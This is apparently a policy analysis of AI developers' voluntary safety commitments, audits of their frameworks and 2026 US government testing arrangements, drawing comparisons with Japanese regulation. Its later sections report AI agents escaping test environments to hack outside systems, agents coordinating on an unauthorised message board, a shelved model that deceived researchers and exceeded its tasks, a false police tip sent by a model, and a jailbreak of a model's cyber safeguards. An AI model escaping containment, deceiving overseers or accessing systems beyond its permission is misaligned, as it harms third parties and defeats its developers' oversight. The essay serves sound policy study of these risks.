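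Four bodies investigated the disaster, and *Lessons From Fukushima* describes how each doubted that the others would be impartial. One advantage of this rivalry was that no single institution controlled the account of what had gone wrong.

Parliament changed the law in 2012. A more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, replaced NISA that September, and measures against severe accidents became compulsory in July 2013. Existing reactors had to meet new standards or stop operating. In March 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building an emergency control facility to protect against terrorism. Under the old system, the owner would probably have obtained an extension.

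### A false test and a missing test

Before 2023, an outsider checking whether a Daihatsu was safe would have found that the car was approved and that Daihatsu had submitted all the required reports, with nothing in them that looked wrong. But anyone with enough money could have bought the car and repeated a test without relying on Daihatsu's honesty.

The gap at Fukushima was easier to see for someone who knew what to look for. Although the 15.7-metre estimate was secret, an outsider in 2010 could have learned that preparations for severe accidents were voluntary and largely ignored earthquakes and tsunamis, and that TEPCO had not finished its recheck or issued a final report. But every visible sign looked reassuring. The utilities had done what MITI asked in 1992, and TEPCO could truthfully say that it was still studying the tsunami risk. Outsiders could not repeat TEPCO's work because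 it was unfinished.

The difference probably depends more on whether a test was compulsory than on the industry. A carmaker could not sell a model without passing, so an employee who was short of time had a reason to cheat. A utility had no need to falsify an answer on tsunami risk, because it could leave the question open and keep its reactors running. TEPCO did both at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1991 and 1992, when a reactor there had to pass a leak test, staff pumped air into the containment vessel to hide a leak from government inspectors. In those same years, the government was deciding to make severe-accident preparations voluntary.

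The risk of falsification returned under binding rules. In 2020 the new regulator found that the Japan Atomic Power Company, which had built the wall at Tokai, had rewritten geological records in its application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga. The regulator suspended its review and in 2024 rejected the application because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

An AI developer under a voluntary agreement is closer to TEPCO in 2008 than to Daihatsu. It can release its model without passing any government test, so it has little reason to forge a result, but it may release the model while still studying the most awkward safety question.

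## Audits of AI developers' voluntary promises

AI developers have publicly promised to test their models, and several groups have checked whether they kept those promises. Most of these audits rely on documents the companies chose to publish, so they can detect a missing report much more reliably than a missing test.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. Another was to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the promises.

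The White House commitments set no standard for success, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to construct one. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own blog posts, research papers, policies and model documentation up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and nothing if the search found no such evidence. Two people scored every case separately and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

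The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

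The early signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited those companies' businesses better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company was already doing. The same may have happened with the targets that Japanese industries set themselves under Keidanren's climate plan.

Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
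|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

The top figure is slightly inflated because companies that made no images or sound still got full marks. The eight that did averaged 84%. The bottom figure may be too high, because the paper's score table gives Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks for securing weights, while its text lists the company among those with zero. A zero for Palantir would lower the average to 17%. Either way, the score is hard to interpret, since companies have a good reason not to describe their security in public.

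The commitment to red-teaming matters most for safety testing. Wang and colleagues found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risks the commitments listed. Five companies had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their models. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a safety forum, since they belonged to the institute's consortium.

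The low average partly reflects signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not frontier developers. On red-teaming, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%, and Google and Meta scored 67%. These scores are respectable, but a point for red-teaming shows only that a company did some red-teaming, not that it could have found a serious fault.

The scores can be too low or too high. A company may have done the work without disclosing it, which usually would not have broken a promise because only one of the eight commitments required public reports. The scorers were also generous when the wording was vague. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

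### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which covered testing in more detail than the previous round of promises. Four more companies joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains how the company would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

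Many signatories missed the deadline or had met only part of the commitment by then. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories that month. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

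By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The twelve included all the large American developers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters among the twenty signatories, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included.

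All three Chinese signatories were among the defaulters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) partly excuses them on the grounds that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on policies of their own. But these companies had signed a promise to publish a policy. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

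### What the frameworks commit companies to

A published framework may commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the frameworks themselves. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

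These scores are low partly because the standard is high, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Aviation had decades to develop its methods, and for some AI risks nobody yet knows what a good safeguard would be. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

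The frameworks did best on who decides whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. They did much worse on letting anyone outside the company check the decision:

- No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders review or help design its evaluations.
- No company promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, so all twelve scored zero.
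- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify.

Words such as "may" and "as appropriate" also left companies free to decide later whether to pause. An agency trying to hold a developer to its framework would have the same trouble the Japanese finance ministry had when it asked banks to avoid "speculative" loans.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had a conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. But Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published the reasons for every score.

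### How companies loosened their frameworks

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and xAI and Google DeepMind both did so while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In a draft from February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" show unredacted documents to outside testers or government agencies. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the August version omitted the thresholds. They may have been badly chosen, but xAI did not explain the change.

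In one version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would treat a model as critical if it could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it removed the number and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors had already released. Although these changes weakened the framework, others expanded it to cover manipulation and the company's internal use of its models.

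OpenAI similarly wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The line drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported it, though OpenAI had already addressed some of that criticism by promising to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to say publicly that it was making an adjustment. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that in April 2025 OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

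Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise that it would pause even if its rivals did not. It published a long explanation, and Stelling and colleagues praise this as a better way to change a framework.

These changes all fit the earlier example of a developer whose rival refuses to test. A pause by one company may also do little for public safety if a less careful company takes its customers. But the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above the thresholds made no exception for what rivals do. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep to the wording of that commitment by raising them.

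Laws are starting to give the frameworks more force. A California statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to have one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices meet both sets of rules. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks could make them keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

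### Publishing a policy and running the tests

Several disputes have concerned late or missing test reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Google said the release was experimental, though people could already use the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own view of which releases needed a report.

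xAI's case was worse, because its framework had promised to share evaluation results and it released Grok 4 without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI ran the tests and broke only the promise to report them. Outsiders could not tell, and the model card that xAI published in August came too late to inform anyone's view of the release.

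None of these audits can reliably separate companies that publish a good policy from companies that run good tests. Wang and colleagues scored red-teaming and reporting separately, but used public documents for both. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would score a careless company that writes well above a careful one that writes little, and they conclude that only independent auditing could tell the two apart. Two companies have promised something similar. G42's framework provides for a yearly external audit of whether the company follows it, and the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored provides for an outside review about once a year. Anthropic limited its review to whether staff followed the procedure, so a reviewer could approve a weak test that staff had carried out correctly.

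The choice of documents can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### The 2026 scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest recent scorecard. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to June 3. Staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

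Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. In risk assessment, the area closest to testing, the top three all got a C+. The reviewers put OpenAI slightly ahead there because it ran a wider range of evaluations and worked with more outside testers. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

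The table compares the three audits for the large American developers. A dash means that the audit did not include the company.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Rank among nine (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 3 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
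| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 7 |

The percentages measure different things, so OpenAI's lower figure in the second column does not show that OpenAI got worse. The ranking is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three audits, which makes it less likely that either ranks high because of one group's method. But the audits rely on many of the same public documents, so a company that is good at publishing would do well in all of them.

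The institute and some of its reviewers campaign for stricter control of AI, which may have made the grading harsher. The survey gives this audit an advantage over the others because companies can use it to describe practices they have not published, although their answers are self-reported. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition.

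In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), Rost doubts that more disclosure would solve the problem. Rost rates six ways of governing AI on six criteria from political theory. Voluntary commitments by AI developers did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and the ability of affected people to contest decisions. American regulation of AI medical devices was strong on accountability because the regulator can order a recall. Rost argues that when a developer defines safety, tests for it and interprets the results, publishing all of this only gives outsiders a more detailed account of the developer's view.

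That argument is persuasive about self-testing, but Rost overstates the case by calling self-reporting the sole accountability mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic had given government testers access to models, and Wang and colleagues awarded them that point for doing so. Rost also devised the framework and was the only rater, and warns that other analysts might disagree with some of the ratings.

### Tests that no law required

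The audits can make developers look worse than they are, because auditors start from the promises and look for gaps. The leading developers did a great deal compared with what the law required. Some companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Rost accepts that developers built evaluation and red-teaming programmes that went beyond any legal requirement, and that several delayed or restricted a release because of their own test results.

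OpenAI twice slowed its own work for safety reasons in 2026. That summer, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week, and later paused training new models for two weeks to improve its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because internal tests could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model on September 3, after extra safety work.

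In the second case, OpenAI withheld a model that had been due to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal account of the internal tests, in which the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

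No law or agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to shelve the model, so it must have had other reasons. Staff had seen in the Hugging Face attack what an uncontrolled agent could do, and the attack had embarrassed the company. GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement was supposed to be working without human help, and few customers would want to leave a deceptive model unsupervised. In the theory section's testing condition, these reasons make up the developer's own gain from a real test, which was probably large here. Some people at OpenAI may also have thought releasing the model was wrong.

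But there was also official pressure. TechSpot notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate, and that OpenAI announced a wider slowdown little more than a week later, in August. A new White House accord on AI followed in September. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made another scandal more damaging. But Anthropic was preparing a share sale and faced the same warning from Sanders, and it insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Politics and the share sales therefore cannot fully explain why OpenAI slowed down when it did.

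The shelved model is good evidence that a developer's own tests can affect release, which is the hardest of the five conditions to secure by asking. It is weaker evidence that tests can do so when the danger falls mainly on people other than the developer's customers. Customers notice when a model lies or exceeds its instructions, but a model that would help someone make a weapon may still work well for them. The August delay over cyberattacks did concern harm to others, and it lasted about four weeks.

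OpenAI also chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass. The public learned about the model that failed, but has no comparable way to check the ones that passed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had recommended that OpenAI bar its leaders from overruling its internal Safety Advisory Group. As long as leaders can overrule the group, OpenAI might release the next model despite the same test results if a rival were about to launch a better one.

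## What government testing agreements with AI developers have delivered

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. There is no public record of a developer shelving a model because of a government tester's findings. In June 2026, however, American officials delayed one frontier model with a request and took two others off the market with an order, so we can now observe how developers respond to requests and to orders.

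### Access from 2024 to May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, test new models before release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published reports on both models, but only after their release.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Customers don't want an assistant that a stranger can hijack, so OpenAI had much the same reason to welcome CAISI's findings as a drug maker has to welcome PMDA's advice.

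CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the agreements allow testing in classified environments and cover models before and after release. Meta was not among the new partners, and in June it came under pressure to join.

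CAISI's more than 40 evaluations look less impressive given its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. A full year's budget spent entirely on 40 evaluations would provide $250,000 for each. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

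CAISI used to publish some of its findings. US Senator Budd (2026) cites two reports, from September 2025 and May 2026, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI could be frank about DeepSeek because anyone can examine its models, but it depends on American developers to supply their next models.

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. That month, Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it publish its research where possible. According to ABC News, CAISI was still publishing nothing in November.

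### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, the president signed an order that gave the security agencies the main role in testing. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
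2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

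"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model for an afternoon and still comply with the order. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never become a covered frontier model. Section 3 expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Haley suspected that Japanese ministries watered down their requests to secure compliance, and the government did the same here when it cut the maximum by two-thirds before asking anyone to comply. Nobody has published evidence on whether testers need 90 days.

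The most detailed criticism of the order, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, since the order has three agencies build the benchmark together. But the lack of an outside check is a weakness, because a model that the NSA wrongly leaves below the threshold is not subject to the 30-day review.

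The federation proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not need money from the developers whose models they would judge. But because they rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than to resist a developer.

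Developers cannot train a model to pass test questions they have not seen, which is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Japanese banks, by contrast, could make their books look better because they knew what the Bank of Japan would check. The order weakens the advantage of secrecy a little by letting officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

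Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a directive addressed to a single company. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its new Fable and Mythos models.

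Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the non-profit's lawsuit over government secrecy, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The reason was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. IT Pro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that the company called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards only in some cases.

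The department withdrew the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had by then trained a new filter, which the company said would block the techniques in Amazon's report 99.9% of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. The government had obtained a change to a product in under three weeks, but it had used binding export controls to get it.

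CAISI's role here shows why it matters whether testers publish their findings. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". As worded, this praise includes the old safeguards, which the Commerce Department had just treated as a danger to national security. CAISI may have said something more careful, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of its view.

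On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while officials worked out how to test new models. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed. The next day it began what it called a limited preview "at their request", according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the preview was to include 20 partners, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

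The general release came on July 9, about two weeks later. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. A White House official rejected that description, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted."

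The official was right about the law, but OpenAI let the government approve its customers one at a time, so it did not act as if the decision were entirely its own. The government had just shut down a rival's best models in an afternoon. OpenAI therefore knew what the Commerce Department could do with an export letter, and did not need a warning like the one MITI gave textile firms in 1952.

The delay of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence so far that an American agency can get time for testing simply by asking. Officials asked for the delay while they were still evaluating the model. No public report describes what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, so the delay is much weaker evidence about what the tests achieved.

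### A framework that outsiders have not read

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reports that the official who announced this on August 3 would not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

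The framework is not classified, but an official reportedly said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy requested the framework's text and terms of participation in August and sued four agencies on September 1. It first received 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides then agreed on disclosure, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration does not appear to have published the framework since.

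Even Japan's 1993 Act, despite its gaps, requires agencies by default to publish common guidelines before giving many firms the same guidance. An unpublished framework fails the disclosure condition more completely than an unpublished test result does. If Protect Democracy is right that Congress has not seen the rules either, nobody outside the participating companies and agencies can tell whether the testers had two days or thirty days.

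Secrecy may also favour large companies. A coalition of groups from left and right has asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. Small developers cannot prepare for a review if they have never seen its terms. Upham argued that informal regulation lasts when it gives firms a share in a protected market, and secret entry requirements could eventually create such a market.

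### When the tests themselves did harm

While officials were writing the framework, several models entered outside systems without permission during their developers' own training and testing. The framework might not have caught these incidents.

| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July | July, with a full report on August 26 |
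| Anthropic | Hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests | Late July |
| Meta | Reached beyond a test environment | Early August |
| Anthropic | Gained unauthorised access to another outside system | September |
| OpenAI | Hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training | September |
| Anthropic | Sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July | October |

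These dates show when the developers told the public, but not always how long they had known. A company can disclose an incident promptly only if it monitors its models closely enough to notice it. OpenAI took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. In the Philadelphia case, the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect the false tip and report it to them.

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of the Hugging Face attack. It published a 37-page technical report and invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The two organisations published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

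That investigation did better on access, independence and disclosure than anything the US government has published about a frontier model in 2026. But OpenAI chose to allow it after the harm had become public, and another developer may not allow a similar investigation.

The incidents also expose a gap in pre-deployment testing. The executive order offers the government access to a model shortly before it goes to trusted partners, but these models caused damage earlier, during the developer's own tests. The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether it will stay in the environment its developer put it in. Because the framework is secret, outside researchers cannot tell whether officials have added a test for this.

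On October 9 the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear what law, if any, supports this requirement.

### The request to keep new models from the British

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model, saying "they're American companies".

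Politico's anonymous sources indicated that the companies would comply, but neither company replied when Kelly asked for confirmation. Kelly adds that it was Anthropic's second refusal within a month to submit a model for testing.

If the companies did comply, this is direct evidence of frontier developers following an informal government request, but it is a poor guide to how they would treat a demanding one. Withholding a model from a second tester takes no work and removes one possible source of delay. Under the theory section's signing condition, complying was almost no burden to the companies, while refusing could have upset a government with considerable leverage over them.

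The US and UK governments both asked for voluntary cooperation, and the US, which had more leverage, apparently prevailed even though UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and a very good reputation. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling Britain the best in the world at this kind of testing.

The request also reduced independent testing, at least before release. A second institute may notice a fault that the Americans missed, and if it agreed with them, their position would be stronger, as it was for the officials Hirata studied.

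The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI would keep its early access and said the institute already had access to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not released publicly because of safety concerns.

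Narayan credited close work with the American government for this outcome. That is good diplomacy, but UK AISI now depends on the consent of both developers, which can decline to share a model, and Washington, which can ask them to decline.

### The September accord

On September 29 the president and six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft had made an agreement with CAISI in May and Amazon had helped find the hole in Fable 5.

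The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
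- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. The president called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. ABC News reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

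The first dates came in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to convene an independent board committee by then.

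The deadlines are an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. On January 1, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the companies have agreed to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. No deadline applies to the finished audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having tested a model.

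Each company also hires its own auditor under the accord. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial accounting. The table compares the accord with the three government arrangements on the five conditions for real safety testing.

| Condition | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 framework | UK AISI | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
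| Adequate access | Good, often without safeguards | Available to the government before release | Usually before release, if the developer agrees | Not specified |
| Time and skill | Small budget, no published minimum time | NSA expertise, 30 days at most, cyberattacks only | Large budget and strong reputation | Depends on the auditor |
| Independent tester | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the company hires the auditor |
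| Results reach an outside checker | Not since mid-2026 | No sign of it | Sometimes | Only the company's board |
| Consequences for release | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Board committee oversees repairs |

On paper, the accord is the only one of the four that makes anyone responsible for ensuring that the company fixes what the testers find, and it assigns that job to a committee of the company's own board.

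### What officials can hold over a developer

Developers have lawful freedom to refuse all of these requests, but American officials have more leverage over them than the voluntary language suggests.

- **Government contracts.** The administration used these against Anthropic in February, in the dispute over military uses. TechTarget doubts that early access under the executive order will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts.
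- **Security designations.** In the same dispute, the supply-chain-risk label threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors too.
- **Export rules.** A letter to a single company can take effect within hours. It needs no new law and no published standard.
- **Access to official programmes.** In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. Participants depend on a law that protects them from liability, and the government has not published the terms of entry.
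- **The prospect of a law.** The accord itself mentions one, and a company that has already built the four layers would find such a law cheaper to obey.

Courts limit some of this pressure, mainly where officials use it to punish speech. They are slow compared with an export letter.

In the theory section's model, this kind of leverage mainly affects whether a developer signs up, not how well it tests. The order against Anthropic was an exception, because the company lost the use of two products after outsiders found a fault in its safeguards. This penalized poor safeguards and gave other developers reason to check their own.

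Penalties work best when people know how to avoid them. Nobody has published how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards must be before the department sends an export letter, or how strong a new filter must be before it withdraws the letter. A developer that fears an unpredictable order may improve its tests, but it may also put its effort into staying on good terms with the White House, which is probably easier.

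### The arguments for and against

The administration argues that voluntary cooperation protects security without slowing American companies. In the executive order, it promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Speed is an advantage of this approach. Officials wrote the framework in two months, and GPT-5.6 was on general sale two weeks after its preview began. Congress could hardly have passed a testing law in that time. According to TechRadar, the White House argues that it has legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation confidential.

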